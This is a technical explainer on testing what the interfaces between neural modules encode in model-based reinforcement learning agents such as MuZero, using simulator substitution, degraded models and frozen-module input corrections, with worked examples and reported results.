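# Testing what the interfaces between neural modules encode: ground-truth substitution, probes, latent transplants and interchange interventions

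## Modules, interfaces and what a module's name claims

Designers of learned agents often build them from several neural networks and name each network after its intended job. An encoder turns camera images or game screens into a vector of numbers. A dynamics model predicts how that vector will change if the agent takes a given action, and a planner compares the predicted futures and chooses an action. Each part with its own inputs and outputs is a module. The vector, state or message that one module passes to another is an interface, and the job in a module's name is its labelled role. Most such agents come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment from experience and uses it to earn more reward.

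A module's name describes what its designers intended it to do. Training adjusts the weights of all the networks to reduce the loss, a measure of error that often covers only the final output. An agent can therefore win its games while its "dynamics model" computes something other than the environment's dynamics. That matters to anyone who wants to read the agent's expectations off the model, reuse the model for another task, or predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. To find out what a module does, researchers replace learned values at the interface with correct ones, try to read known variables out of the vector passed there, or copy that vector from one episode into another.

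### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent that learned to play the three board games and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched through future moves with the true rules as its simulator. MuZero searches with a model it has learned, which consists of three functions:

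z⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(zᵏ⁺¹, uᵏ) = g(zᵏ, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ)

The encoder h compresses the observations so far into a vector z⁰, called the latent state. The dynamics model g takes a latent state and a possible action a, and returns the next latent state and the reward u. The prediction head f takes a latent state and returns a policy p, a probability for each action, and a value v, the expected total future reward from that state, with later rewards counting for less. The superscript counts imagined steps, and g produces every state after z⁰ without new observations.

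A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search ties the functions together. It grows a tree whose root is z⁰ and whose branches are actions. Each simulation starts at the root and, at every node, follows the action with the largest score

Q(z,a) + c · p(a|z) · √(Σ_b N(z,b)) / (1 + N(z,a)),

where Q is the estimated return of the action so far, N counts how often the search has tried it, and c is a slowly growing weight. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, g supplies a new latent state and a reward, f supplies its value and policy, and the search updates Q along the path it took. MuZero runs 800 such simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then draws its real move from the visit counts at the root. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, call p the policy prior, to keep it apart from the policy that the whole search produces. The prior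 steers the search before g has simulated anything, so a good move is weak evidence of a good g.

To train, MuZero encodes the first moment of a stretch of recorded play and unrolls g for five steps along the actions the agent took. The loss sums three errors at each step: predicted reward against the reward received, predicted value against the return that followed, and predicted policy against the visit counts of the search. Gradients run back through f, g and h together. No term compares zᵏ with the true board, or with the latent state that h would produce from the board k moves later. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

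### Why joint training does not enforce the names

Suppose any invertible function on latent vectors, for instance one that shuffles and stretches the coordinates, is applied to the output of h. If g undoes it on the way in and reapplies it on the way out, and f undoes it on the way in, every predicted reward, value and policy stays the same. The loss also stays the same, apart from a small penalty on large weights. Training therefore does not determine which code the modules use, so no coordinate of z has a fixed meaning, and a g from one training run will generally not work with the h from another.

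One module can also do work meant for another. In a game with two actions, five steps allow 2⁵ = 32 action sequences. An encoder with enough capacity could work out the rewards along all 32 from the current screen and store them in z, so that g only has to look up the branch that the actions select. Such a g would satisfy every term of MuZero's loss without simulating anything. This case is extreme, but it is easy to imagine an encoder that does a smaller share of g's work.

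Other agents constrain the latent state more directly. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) trains DreamerV3's latent state to reconstruct the input, to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to agree with the dynamics model's prediction. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) drops reconstruction and trains the latent state through predictions of the next encoded latent, the reward and the value. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses neither reward nor reconstruction and trains its model, LeWM, to predict the next latent, with a regulariser that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution.

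The regulariser is needed because next-latent prediction has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every observation to the same constant, the predictor can achieve zero error even though the latent carries no information about the observation. Requiring the latents to have a Gaussian spread prevents this collapse by forcing them to differ from one another, but it does not specify how they should differ.

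How an agent chooses its actions also affects how much can be inferred from its reward about the accuracy of its dynamics model. DreamerV3 uses its dynamics model to generate experience for training, but when it plays, it samples actions from a policy network without looking ahead. TD-MPC2 plans at every step, with help from a policy prior. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports that both can earn high reward with inaccurate latent predictions. One possible explanation it offers is that the policy and value networks make up for the errors. An architecture diagram will not settle whether they do. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) points out that the same backbone can serve prediction, control, memory or planning, depending on its objective and how it receives its updates.

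### Value-equivalent models

An absence of environment state from z need not be a fault. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent of limited capacity should model only what its planning needs, and they give this a precise form. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator computes

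(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S′) ],

where A is an action drawn from π, S′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor below 1. In words: act once according to π, collect the reward, and add the discounted worth of wherever that leads. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same answer for every π in Π and every v in V. They may disagree about which state comes next, so long as the disagreement leaves all these expectations alone. If two possible successors are worth the same under every function in V, a model may confuse them freely.

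How much freedom value equivalence leaves depends on the set of policies Π and the set of functions V. Suppose an environment has ten states and two actions, and the rewards are known. A table of transition probabilities then has (10 − 1) · 10 · 2 = 180 free numbers. If a model must give the right answers for two independent policies and three independent functions, Grimm and colleagues' bound still allows a family of models with up to 10 · (10 · 2 − 2 · 3) = 140 dimensions. With ten independent functions instead of three, the bound is zero and only the true transitions meet the requirement. The true model is value equivalent for any Π and V, so value equivalence allows an agent to discard state but doesn't require it to.

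*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a later version that drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give the true long-run value of every policy in Π. According to He and colleagues, a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error in these values. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the model towards value equivalence, but not towards encoding the board. In their survey of representations, *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) say that MuZero's ideal encoder supports only correct values and rewards, whereas its successor EfficientZero also trains the latent state to predict the next latent state.

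So "dynamics model" is ambiguous unless we say what the model should predict. A g that cannot reproduce the position of a chess piece has failed as a simulator of chess, but it may still be faultless as a value-equivalent model.

### Environment state and sufficient Markov state

The environment state s is whatever, at a given moment, fixes the odds of everything that can happen next once the action is known. In a computer game it is the relevant contents of the program's memory. Under partial observability the agent receives an observation o that may leave out part of s, and it has to carry the missing part forward from earlier observations, if it ever saw it. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe an agent that does this with a recurrent update,

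z_{t+1} = U(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t),

and they set out conditions under which z_t can stand in for the whole history H_t of observations and actions:

E[r_t | H_t, a_t] = R(z_t, a_t)

P(z_{t+1} | H_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)

The equations require z to predict both the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. If both hold, the best policy that uses only z achieves as much reward as the best policy that uses the full history. A stricter condition replaces the second equation with P(o_{t+1} | H_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1} | z_t, a_t), which requires z to predict the next observation as well as the full history does. Because U computes the next z from the current z and that observation, z then also predicts its own next value, and the guarantee holds at each step.

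A latent state z that predicts rewards and observations in this way is a sufficient Markov state, meaning that once z is known, the rest of the past doesn't help predict the future under any actions. The classic example is the belief state, the exact probability of each environment state given the history. A stack of the last few frames is often not sufficient, because relevant information may have appeared only in earlier frames.

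Ni and colleagues show that these requirements can be ordered from strongest to weakest. Every encoder that predicts observations and rewards also predicts rewards and its own next latent, and every encoder that does the latter preserves the optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse, so an agent can act optimally on much less than a sufficient Markov state. *Compact but Moving* (2026) treats sufficiency as a property to test separately, because training can produce a latent state that has few dimensions but is not sufficient.

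### Three claims in one label

Someone who calls z a memory of the situation, or g a dynamics model, makes as many as three claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

The claim of content is that the interface carries a given variable, so an outside observer with access to z could recover the variable better than by guessing from its overall frequency. This claim can be true even if no later module reads that information.

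Use is the claim that later modules depend on the variable, so their outputs would change if its trace in z changed and the rest of z stayed the same. In an agent like DreamerV3, content can easily occur without use. The reconstruction loss encourages z to store the pattern on a background wall, but the policy network may ignore that pattern.

The function claim is that the module maps inputs to outputs as its name implies. Given a latent state and an action, a dynamics model should predict the latent state that the real transition would produce, or at least the resulting reward and value. A planner should choose by comparing predicted futures, and its choice should change when the predictions change. The function claim can be false even when the use claim is true. For example, a "planner" that follows the policy prior and ignores its simulated rewards depends on z and may choose well, but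 it does not plan. Kim lists a related error among common evaluation mistakes, which is treating variables decoded from a representation as evidence of planning.

The claim that a network uses some information is causal, so an experimenter has to intervene to test it. An intervention replaces the value a variable would normally take with a chosen one and lets everything downstream run as usual. This is unusually easy in a neural network, because one can halt the computation after h, overwrite all or part of z, and resume. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from another run of the same network.

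### The corridor agent

A toy agent shows how much two accounts of the same latent state can differ. The agent is in a corridor that ends in a red door and a blue door, one on the left and one on the right. A sign, visible at every step, shows which colour is on the left. This layout varies between episodes but is fixed within each one. Only at the first step, the agent sees a key, which is red or blue with equal probability. Opening the door that matches the key earns a reward of 1, and opening the other earns 0. A recurrent encoder updates the latent state z at each step, and at the end a planner uses z to choose left or right.

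| Key | Door on the left | Turn that pays |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | left |
| red | blue | right |
| blue | red | right |
| blue | blue | left |

If training succeeds and the agent earns a reward of 1 every time, z may store the key's colour. In that case, the encoder writes the colour into z at the first step and preserves it, adds the layout from the sign afresh at each step, and leaves the planner to compute the turn at the end. Alternatively, z may store the turn itself. The encoder then combines key and sign at the start and carries "left" or "right" down the corridor, so the planner only has to output it. The labels "encoder" and "planner" fit the first agent well, but in the second the encoder computes the turn, which is meant to be the planner's job.

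Ordinary episodes do not distinguish the two agents, because both make the same moves and earn the same reward. But their latent states are sufficient for different predictions. Key colour, layout and position in the corridor together form a sufficient Markov state. Turn and position predict the reward of every sequence of actions, but they do not form a sufficient Markov state. Red and blue keys are equally likely, so the turn gives no information about the layout, and hence none about what the sign will show at the next step. MuZero's loss would not penalise a latent state that encoded the turn but not the sign, whereas a reconstruction loss like DreamerV3's would.

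Adding the sign complicates this, because the turn and the layout together determine the key's colour. For example, if the turn is left and the red door is on the left, the key was red. A latent state that holds the turn and the current layout therefore also contains information about the key's colour, so finding the colour there does not refute the turn hypothesis. Switching the doors and the sign when the agent is halfway down the corridor would distinguish the two accounts. An agent that stores the colour would go to the matching door's new side, while an agent whose encoder only carries the turn forward would go to its old side.

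## Replacing the learned dynamics model with the true simulator

Many learned agents act in environments that are computer programs. An experimenter can replace the learned dynamics model g in the planner with the environment's own program, the true simulator, which then computes what each action leads to. This swap is one form of ground-truth substitution. The planner, the value function and the policy prior stay frozen, with the weights and settings they had at the end of training. If the agent then earns more reward, errors in g were probably lowering its reward before the swap. If it earns the same, g may have been accurate, or the agent may have been ignoring g.

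### The procedure

MuZero's prediction head f accepts only latent states. A simulator returns something else, such as a board position or the contents of a games console's memory. The experimenter therefore has to turn each simulated state into an observation and pass it through the encoder h before f can evaluate it. Where the usual search computes

(z′, u) = g(z, a),

the altered search computes

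(s′, r) = Sim(s, a)

o′ = render(s′)

z′ = h(o₁, …, o_t, …, o′).

Here s is the simulator's state, r is the true reward, and the dots after o_t stand for observations simulated earlier on the same branch. For a planner like MuZero's, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Freeze the agent after training, including its search settings.
2. At each real move, save the simulator's state and the recent observations. Encode the observations to get the root of the tree, as usual.
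3. Give every node of the tree its own simulator state and observation history, alongside its latent state.
4. When the search tries a new action at a node, load that node's simulator state and run the simulator for one step of the agent. Keep the new state and the true reward.
5. Render the new state, add the observation to the history, and encode the history.
6. Apply f to the result, and update the tree with the true reward and the value from f.
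7. When the simulations run out, choose a move from the visit counts, restore the state saved in step 2, and make the move.
8. Repeat the episodes with g back in place and the same number of simulations per move, and compare the rewards.

In Atari games, MuZero's encoder reads the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, and in chess it reads the last 100 positions. A few moves down the search tree, its input therefore mixes real and simulated observations. If these are in the wrong order, even a perfect simulator could appear to hurt performance. To catch such mistakes, one can replay a recorded episode's actions through the altered search code and check that the observations match the recording.

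Re-encoding also makes the test results depend on the encoder, h. If h drops the position of a pawn, f's predictions will be wrong at every node where that pawn matters, however exact the simulator is. The swap still gives f a kind of input it was trained on, because MuZero's training applies f to freshly encoded latents as well as to latents that g has produced. However, f may still be tuned to g's particular errors, a problem called co-adaptation.

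### Information that the simulator adds

A simulator can supply more than transitions. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three things that AlphaZero's search took from the rules of the game: the next position, the legal moves at each node, and the end of the game. MuZero gets the legal moves only at the root, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree, it relies on f to give illegal moves a low probability. It can also search past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value. If the simulator removes illegal moves and stops the search at the end of the game, the agent may improve even if g predicted the result of every legal move correctly. In the fairest comparison, both versions of the search get the legal moves and the stopping rule.

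The simulator's saved state may also contain facts that the agent never observed or has forgotten. Suppose the corridor agent's encoder failed to store the key's colour. With a learned model, the agent would pick the right door half the time and get an average reward of 0.5. The simulator's saved state includes the key, so the planner can try both doors in simulation and find the one that gives the reward. The average reward rises to 1 because the simulator supplies the information that the encoder lost, even though g may have predicted the consequences of everything in z as well as possible.

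Chance events can leak in the same way. If the saved state includes the random number generator, every simulated branch reproduces the random draws that the real episode is about to make. Using a fresh random seed for each simulation prevents this. To keep hidden variables from leaking, the search can sample them from the belief state. This takes more work because it requires computing the belief state and replaying each branch from the root instead of loading stored states.

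### Go with a learned and a perfect model

The 2019 paper that introduced MuZero included an early comparison of learned and perfect dynamics. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave fully trained versions of MuZero and AlphaZero more time per move in Go. At up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as a search in training, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which used the true rules. If small errors in g had built up badly along each branch, MuZero should have fallen behind as its tree grew.

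This is good evidence that g was adequate for the searches MuZero ran in Go. However, the two agents had separately trained networks of different sizes, so the comparison is not a frozen substitution. MuZero's value function and policy prior could have made up for some of its model's errors, or AlphaZero's could have been slightly worse.

Longer searches helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. Its average Atari score rose until about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, and it played well even when it followed the policy prior alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model might be less accurate in Atari. Replacing the model with the true simulator while keeping everything else frozen can test that explanation, because it removes only the model's inaccuracy.

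### A frozen swap in seven tasks

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran this test a year later in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts; the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban; 9×9 Go; and three control problems, which were swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a simulated cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator in every task except Go, testing ten agents per task. These agents had trained with 10 to 50 search simulations per move and were tested with up to 625.

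Across the seven tasks, searching with the simulator at 25, 125 and 625 simulations raised the reward by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the agents' normal play. But more search helped more reliably with the simulator than with the learned model. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the reward, where 1 means that the reward always rose with more simulations. An asterisk marks correlations that were not significantly different from zero.

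| Task | With the learned model | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25* | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32* | 0.48 |
| Hero | −0.12* | 0.08* |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23* | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

In Minipacman, longer searches hurt the agent when it used g and helped it when it used the simulator, which suggests that errors in g were spoiling the longer searches. The 2-point figure understates the difference between the models at equal search length, because it compares the simulator with normal play, which used the short searches the agents had trained with. With g at 625 simulations, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points below normal play.

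Ms. Pacman is the exception to the small gains, with a score that more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator's saved state includes when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't tell from the four frames it observes. Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may therefore exceed what any realistic model could achieve. Measuring how much of the improvement came from better transitions would require a run that samples the ghosts' timer from the belief state.

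The gain could be as small as 2 points even if the learned models were far from perfect, because better planning had little room to raise the scores in several tasks. In Sokoban the agents already solved 96% of the levels, so even a flawless planner could have added only about 4 points. In several other tasks, planning mattered little by the time the agent was playing. Turning the search off and following the policy prior lowered the score by a median of only 7.4 points. Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents that searched during training but not afterwards. These agents reached between 88% and 100% of full MuZero's score in six of the eight tasks, but only 33% in Acrobot and 55% in Go. Acrobot is therefore the most informative of the seven swaps, since the agent needs its planner there, whereas in Hero the planner can add little whichever model it uses.

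Swapping in the simulator at play time also doesn't measure what g contributed during training. Agents that looked only one step ahead in training, and followed the policy prior afterwards, reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's score. Agents that used full search for learning and for collecting data, but not in the final test, reached 90.3%. A model can therefore help a great deal in training and produce a policy prior so good that the agent no longer needs the model. Replacing g at play time would then have no effect, even though g had helped train the policy.

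### Swapping the search algorithm

Hamrick and colleagues got their most dramatic result when they replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignores the policy prior and chooses the action with the highest value. It passes the largest value found on each branch back to the root, whereas Monte Carlo tree search would pass back an average. Any amount of this breadth-first search made performance collapse, whether it used the learned model or the simulator.

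In Sokoban, an agent searching with five simulations did much worse than the policy prior did with no search. There are five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each of them once. With exact transitions and true rewards, the agent then only had to pick the action whose successor had the highest value. Since the simulator had removed all error in the dynamics, the problem had to be in the values. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to the value function, but that function reads re-encoded latents, so the encoder may also contribute.

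Taking a maximum makes such errors worse. Suppose five actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The largest estimate is then too high by 1.16σ on average. With 25 candidates, the excess grows to 1.97σ. MuZero's training data contain few unlikely actions, so the value function probably has larger errors for them, and the highest estimate will often belong to an action that the agent has good reason to avoid. Tree search is less affected because it averages its estimates and the policy prior steers it away from those actions.

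The same weakness appeared more gradually when Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model g, reward rose slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, reward rose further, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but it levelled off well below that of agents trained on the new kind of maze, and it fell at 3,125 simulations. The simulator only delayed the decline because the search still relied on values and a policy prior that had not generalised to the new mazes.

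Breadth-first search changes several things at once, so its collapse doesn't isolate the effect of the policy prior. He and colleagues changed the prior alone. They trained MuZero on three deterministic games whose state the agent can fully observe: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout. In each game they compared four searches, pairing either g or the true model with either the learned policy prior or a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. To keep the value network from hiding errors in the model, they estimated the value at the edge of the tree by playing random actions in the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

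With a uniform prior and the true model, this search has no learned part, so it measures how well the search procedure does on its own. The learned model did far worse under the same conditions. It supported some planning in Cart Pole after enough training, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When He and colleagues restored the policy prior, planning with the learned model beat the policy prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning with the true model did. It didn't beat the policy prior in Breakout.

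They traced the failures to actions that the agent seldom takes. For a state and a sequence of n actions, let r₀, …, r_{n−1} be the rewards that the true environment would give and u₀, …, u_{n−1} the rewards that g predicts. The value error is

| Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ |,

with both sums running from k = 0 to n − 1. The error was close to zero over short horizons when the agent followed its own policy, and it grew with n. He and colleagues then went through every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. Models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning where it could be most useful, since a search can't discover a better policy if the model undervalues it.

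The policy prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search on actions for which g is roughly right. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the value error along the branches the search explored was smaller with the policy prior than with the uniform one. This helps explain why Hamrick and colleagues found small gains from perfect dynamics while He and colleagues found large errors in the dynamics model. Hamrick and colleagues kept the value function and the policy prior, which masked much of the error in g. However, the test by He and colleagues is harsher than MuZero's ordinary play, because its random playouts of 128 steps go far beyond the ten steps for which they had trained the model in Lunar Lander.

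### Perfect dynamics during training

The simulator can also replace a learned model while the agent is still learning. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that use a model to train their policy and value networks and not to choose actions at play time. Such an agent estimates the worth of an action by simulating a few steps and adding the learned value V of the state where the simulation stops:

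Qⁿ(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{n−1} + γⁿV(s_n).

(The formula omits a bonus for random behaviour that their main algorithm adds.) With exact dynamics, a larger n replaces more of the learned value with true rewards, so the agent should learn faster. Both the value network and the policy network in these experiments take the environment state as input, so re-encoding is unnecessary.

They trained agents on five control tasks, with nine random seeds and simulations of up to 30 steps. Nearly all versions did best with five steps or fewer, and the learning curves with the simulator looked much like those with a neural network model. They concluded that the model's accuracy was not the bottleneck. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), which extended the study, pooled the results across tasks and found a modest benefit that the separate learning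 curves had obscured. When agents used the simulations to improve the value network's training targets, perfect dynamics raised final performance by up to about 20%. When agents used them to improve the policy directly, perfect dynamics did not improve final performance, and agents with the neural network model learned slightly faster. In four small discrete games, simulated steps didn't help even with perfect dynamics.

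Palenicek and colleagues then looked for the bottleneck. Longer simulations make the training targets noisier, but the same pattern appeared in agents with deterministic policies and in agents that averaged over as many as 30 simulations. Changing the discount factor made no difference either. They also compared the targets and found that their averages hardly changed with n, which means the learned value function was already about right on average and the simulator had little to correct.

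Direct policy improvement faced a different obstacle. This method requires computing how a small change in the policy affects every later state in the simulation, and the resulting gradients can explode. In the Halfcheetah task, they exploded from 3 steps onwards with the true simulator but only from 20 steps with the learned model, so a model can be easier to learn from than the simulator even when it is less accurate.

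### Replacing a simulator with a learned model

The reverse substitution, replacing the simulator with a learned model, tests whether a planner that works well with the simulator depends on it. *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for a robot arm that tidies objects on a table. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes sequences of actions, such as picking up a pen and putting it into a holder. A physics simulator containing a copy of the real table plays out each action. The vision-language model judges from the simulated images whether the action worked, and proposes a correction if it did not.

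The complete system succeeded in 88.8% of 80 trials. When Xu and colleagues replaced the simulator with a video generation model, the success rate fell to 21.3%. In one case, the robot had to put a pen into a holder with an apple on top. The simulator correctly predicted that the pen would slip off the apple, but the generated video showed the pen going in.

A version of the planner that could not revise its plans after simulated failures succeeded in 35.0% of trials, more than the version with the video model. On three tasks, the version without revision succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, while the one with the video model succeeded in only 14. The planner clearly used the video model's predictions, and misleading ones apparently did more harm than having no way to act on simulated failures.

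It is less clear from this result how bad the video model was. Each generated video started from a real camera image so that errors would not accumulate from one action to the next. But the robot has to perform an action before the camera can record its effect on the table, so this may also have shortened the planner's lookahead. Xu and colleagues reconstructed the physics simulator from camera images, so it was not the ground truth either, and it accounted for 11% of the complete system's failures.

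### Reading a gain, a loss or no change

If the simulator produces a large gain, and leaked information can't explain it, then errors in g were costing the agent reward. The gain also shows that the planner makes use of better predictions when it gets them, which supports the planner's own label. One might object that a value-equivalent model was never meant to predict states. But the search only uses g to obtain rewards and, through f, values and policy priors. In a deterministic environment, a value-equivalent model would satisfy

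u + γv(g's next latent) = r + γv(re-encoded next latent)

at every node. If that held everywhere, and the policy priors matched too, the search would choose the same moves with either model and the agent couldn't gain. A real gain therefore counts against g even by the more lenient standard.

Performance can drop when the simulator replaces g, even if g describes the environment less accurately. Longer and more exact searches can lead the planner to states that f has never had to evaluate, as in the new Minipacman mazes, or expose a weakness in the learning method, as in Halfcheetah. The later modules may also be co-adapted to g. An error in the rendering or frame order would also lower performance, so it is worth ruling out first.

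No change is the hardest result to interpret because it has at least four possible explanations, each with a likely example in the experiments above. The learned model may be adequate for the search, as with g in Go. The planner may not be using the model, as in Hero. Some other part may be limiting the agent, as with the value function in Sokoban under breadth-first search. Or the agent may already be close to the best possible score, as in normal play in Sokoban, where the agents solved 96% of levels. Several of these explanations can be true together.

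### Making the model worse on purpose

Replacing g with something worse helps tell these explanations apart. The simplest replacement is an identity model, which returns the latent state unchanged whatever the action, along with a constant reward, so the search has no information about the consequences of actions. When all the Q-values are equal, MuZero's search always picks the action with the largest p(a)/(1 + N(a)), so the visit counts end up roughly proportional to the policy prior. If the agent plays as well with the identity model as it did with g, g was contributing little beyond the policy prior at play time.

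| Why the simulator adds nothing | Effect of an identity model | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is adequate | Reward falls | Predicted rewards and values are accurate at the nodes the search visits |
| The planner doesn't use the model | No change | The agent nearly always makes the policy prior's favourite move |
| Another part is the limit | Reward may or may not fall | Reward rises with a better value function or another search algorithm |
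| The task is at its ceiling | Reward may or may not fall | A harder version of the task opens a gap between g and the simulator |

The identity model shows whether the planner needs its learned model or ignores it. Further checks are needed to tell whether another component limits performance or performance is already at its ceiling. To test whether the value function is the limit, an experimenter can estimate the values at the edge of the search tree from long runs of the true simulator under the agent's own policy. If using these values raises reward but using exact transitions alone does not, the value function was the limit. To test for a ceiling, the experimenter can use harder cases, such as unseen mazes, that leave room for the simulator to improve performance.

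Gradually degrading the simulator gives a finer measure than a single replacement with perfect dynamics. With probability ε, the altered simulator executes a random action instead of the planner's. At ε = 0 the dynamics are perfect, and at ε = 1 the prediction no longer depends on the chosen action. Plotting reward against ε shows how much error the planner tolerates. If reward barely drops up to ε = 0.3, then seeing no gain from perfect dynamics is little evidence that g is accurate, because the agent would do about as well with a model that was often wrong. If reward drops steeply from the start and the agent still does as well with g as with the perfect simulator, the evidence that g is accurate is much stronger.

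The advantage of this kind of degradation over adding noise to the latent state is that every wrong prediction is still a possible state of the environment. The modules h and f therefore receive realistic inputs, and a drop in reward is easier to attribute to the false prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also use a corrupted simulator in their work on latent prediction.

The degraded model has to go into an agent that has finished training, because an agent trained with it could learn to work around its errors. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent called I2A, whose policy network receives simulated futures as extra input and learns how to interpret them, including their errors. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version in which the environment model is trained beforehand and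 then fixed, and the policy combines the model's simulations with a second path that bypasses the model. If a new I2A were trained with a poor model, its policy network could learn to discount the bad predictions and rely on the second path, and it might earn nearly the same reward. That would show that an agent of this design can manage without a good model, but an existing agent that had learned to trust accurate simulations could still fail badly if its model were replaced with the poor one.

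Training a new agent around an identity model tests whether simulating the future helps the original agent. The new agent has the same networks and does the same amount of computation, but its simulations contain no information about the future. If it performs much worse, neither size nor extra computation can explain the gap, so the simulated futures must have helped the original at some point in training or play.

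## Feeding correct inputs to a learned module, and what confounds the result

Ground-truth substitution can also replace a module's input. Suppose a self-driving agent's perception module estimates the positions of nearby cars and passes them to a planner. An experimenter can give the unchanged planner the true positions and see whether the agent drives better. If it does, perception errors were probably hurting the agent, and the planner treats that part of its input as car positions, as its designers intended. If the agent drives worse, the planner may still treat that input as car positions, because training may have fitted it to the estimates rather than the true positions.

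### The procedure

Let g be the upstream module, f the downstream module, and ĉ = g(x) the message that g sends for an input x. If c is the true value of that message, y the correct final answer and L a loss, the test compares

R_learned = E[L(y, f(ĉ))] with R_true = E[L(y, f(c))]

while f stays frozen. For an agent that acts, the experimenter compares rewards over whole episodes.

Ground-truth substitution requires an interface with a known format, such as a list of objects or a set of scores for named attributes. MuZero's latent state has no such format, so an experimenter can't directly write a bishop's true position into it. To insert the key's true colour in the corridor agent, an experimenter would first have to find where z stores it, if z stores it at all.

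In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied the test to a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists the words that fit the image, a language model turns them into 500 candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the best one. Crowd workers corrected the output of one component, the rest of the system ran on the corrected output, and workers then rated the new captions. Of 1,000 images, 57.8% originally had a satisfactory caption. Correcting the detector's words raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model's sentences to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker's choice to 73.6%. The system's designers had expected the detector to be a better target for improvement than the reranker.

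When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%, a drop of about seven images in 1,000. The language model had more accurate input, but it often couldn't build a sensible sentence around the corrected verbs and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

### Two examples with one number

In the simplest cases, an encoder sends a single number and a downstream module multiplies it by a weight. The downstream module is meant to output the true variable x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Its error is the mean squared difference between its output and x.

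In example (a), the encoder sends 0.5x and the downstream module has learned a weight of 2. The output is 2 · 0.5x = x, so the error is 0. Substituting the true x changes the output to 2x and raises the error to E[(2x − x)²] = 1. Since 0.5x already determines x, the substitution supplied no missing information. The error rose only because the downstream weight was learned for inputs half as large.

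In example (b), the encoder sends x + n, where n is independent noise with variance 1. The best weight is E[x(x + n)] / E[(x + n)²] = 1/2, because a module that can't separate signal from noise should shrink its estimate towards the mean. The error is E[(0.5x + 0.5n − x)²] = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Substituting the true x removes the noise but not the shrinkage, so the error falls only to E[(0.5x − x)²] = 0.25. If the experimenter retrains the downstream module on true values, its weight becomes 1 and the error falls to 0, so the frozen test shows only half of the available gain.

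With noise of variance σ², the learned weight is 1/(1 + σ²) and the original error is e = σ²/(1 + σ²). Substitution reduces the error to e², so the frozen test captures a share 1 − e = 1/(1 + σ²) of the possible gain, which is only a quarter at σ² = 3. The noisier the upstream module is, the more the test understates the benefit of fixing it.

Training a downstream weight on each kind of input and testing it on both gives the following errors:

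| Example | Downstream weight learned from | Error with the encoder's message | Error with the true x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | encoder's message | 0 | 1 |
| (a) | true x | 0.25 | 0 |
| (b) | encoder's message | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (b) | true x | 1 | 0 |

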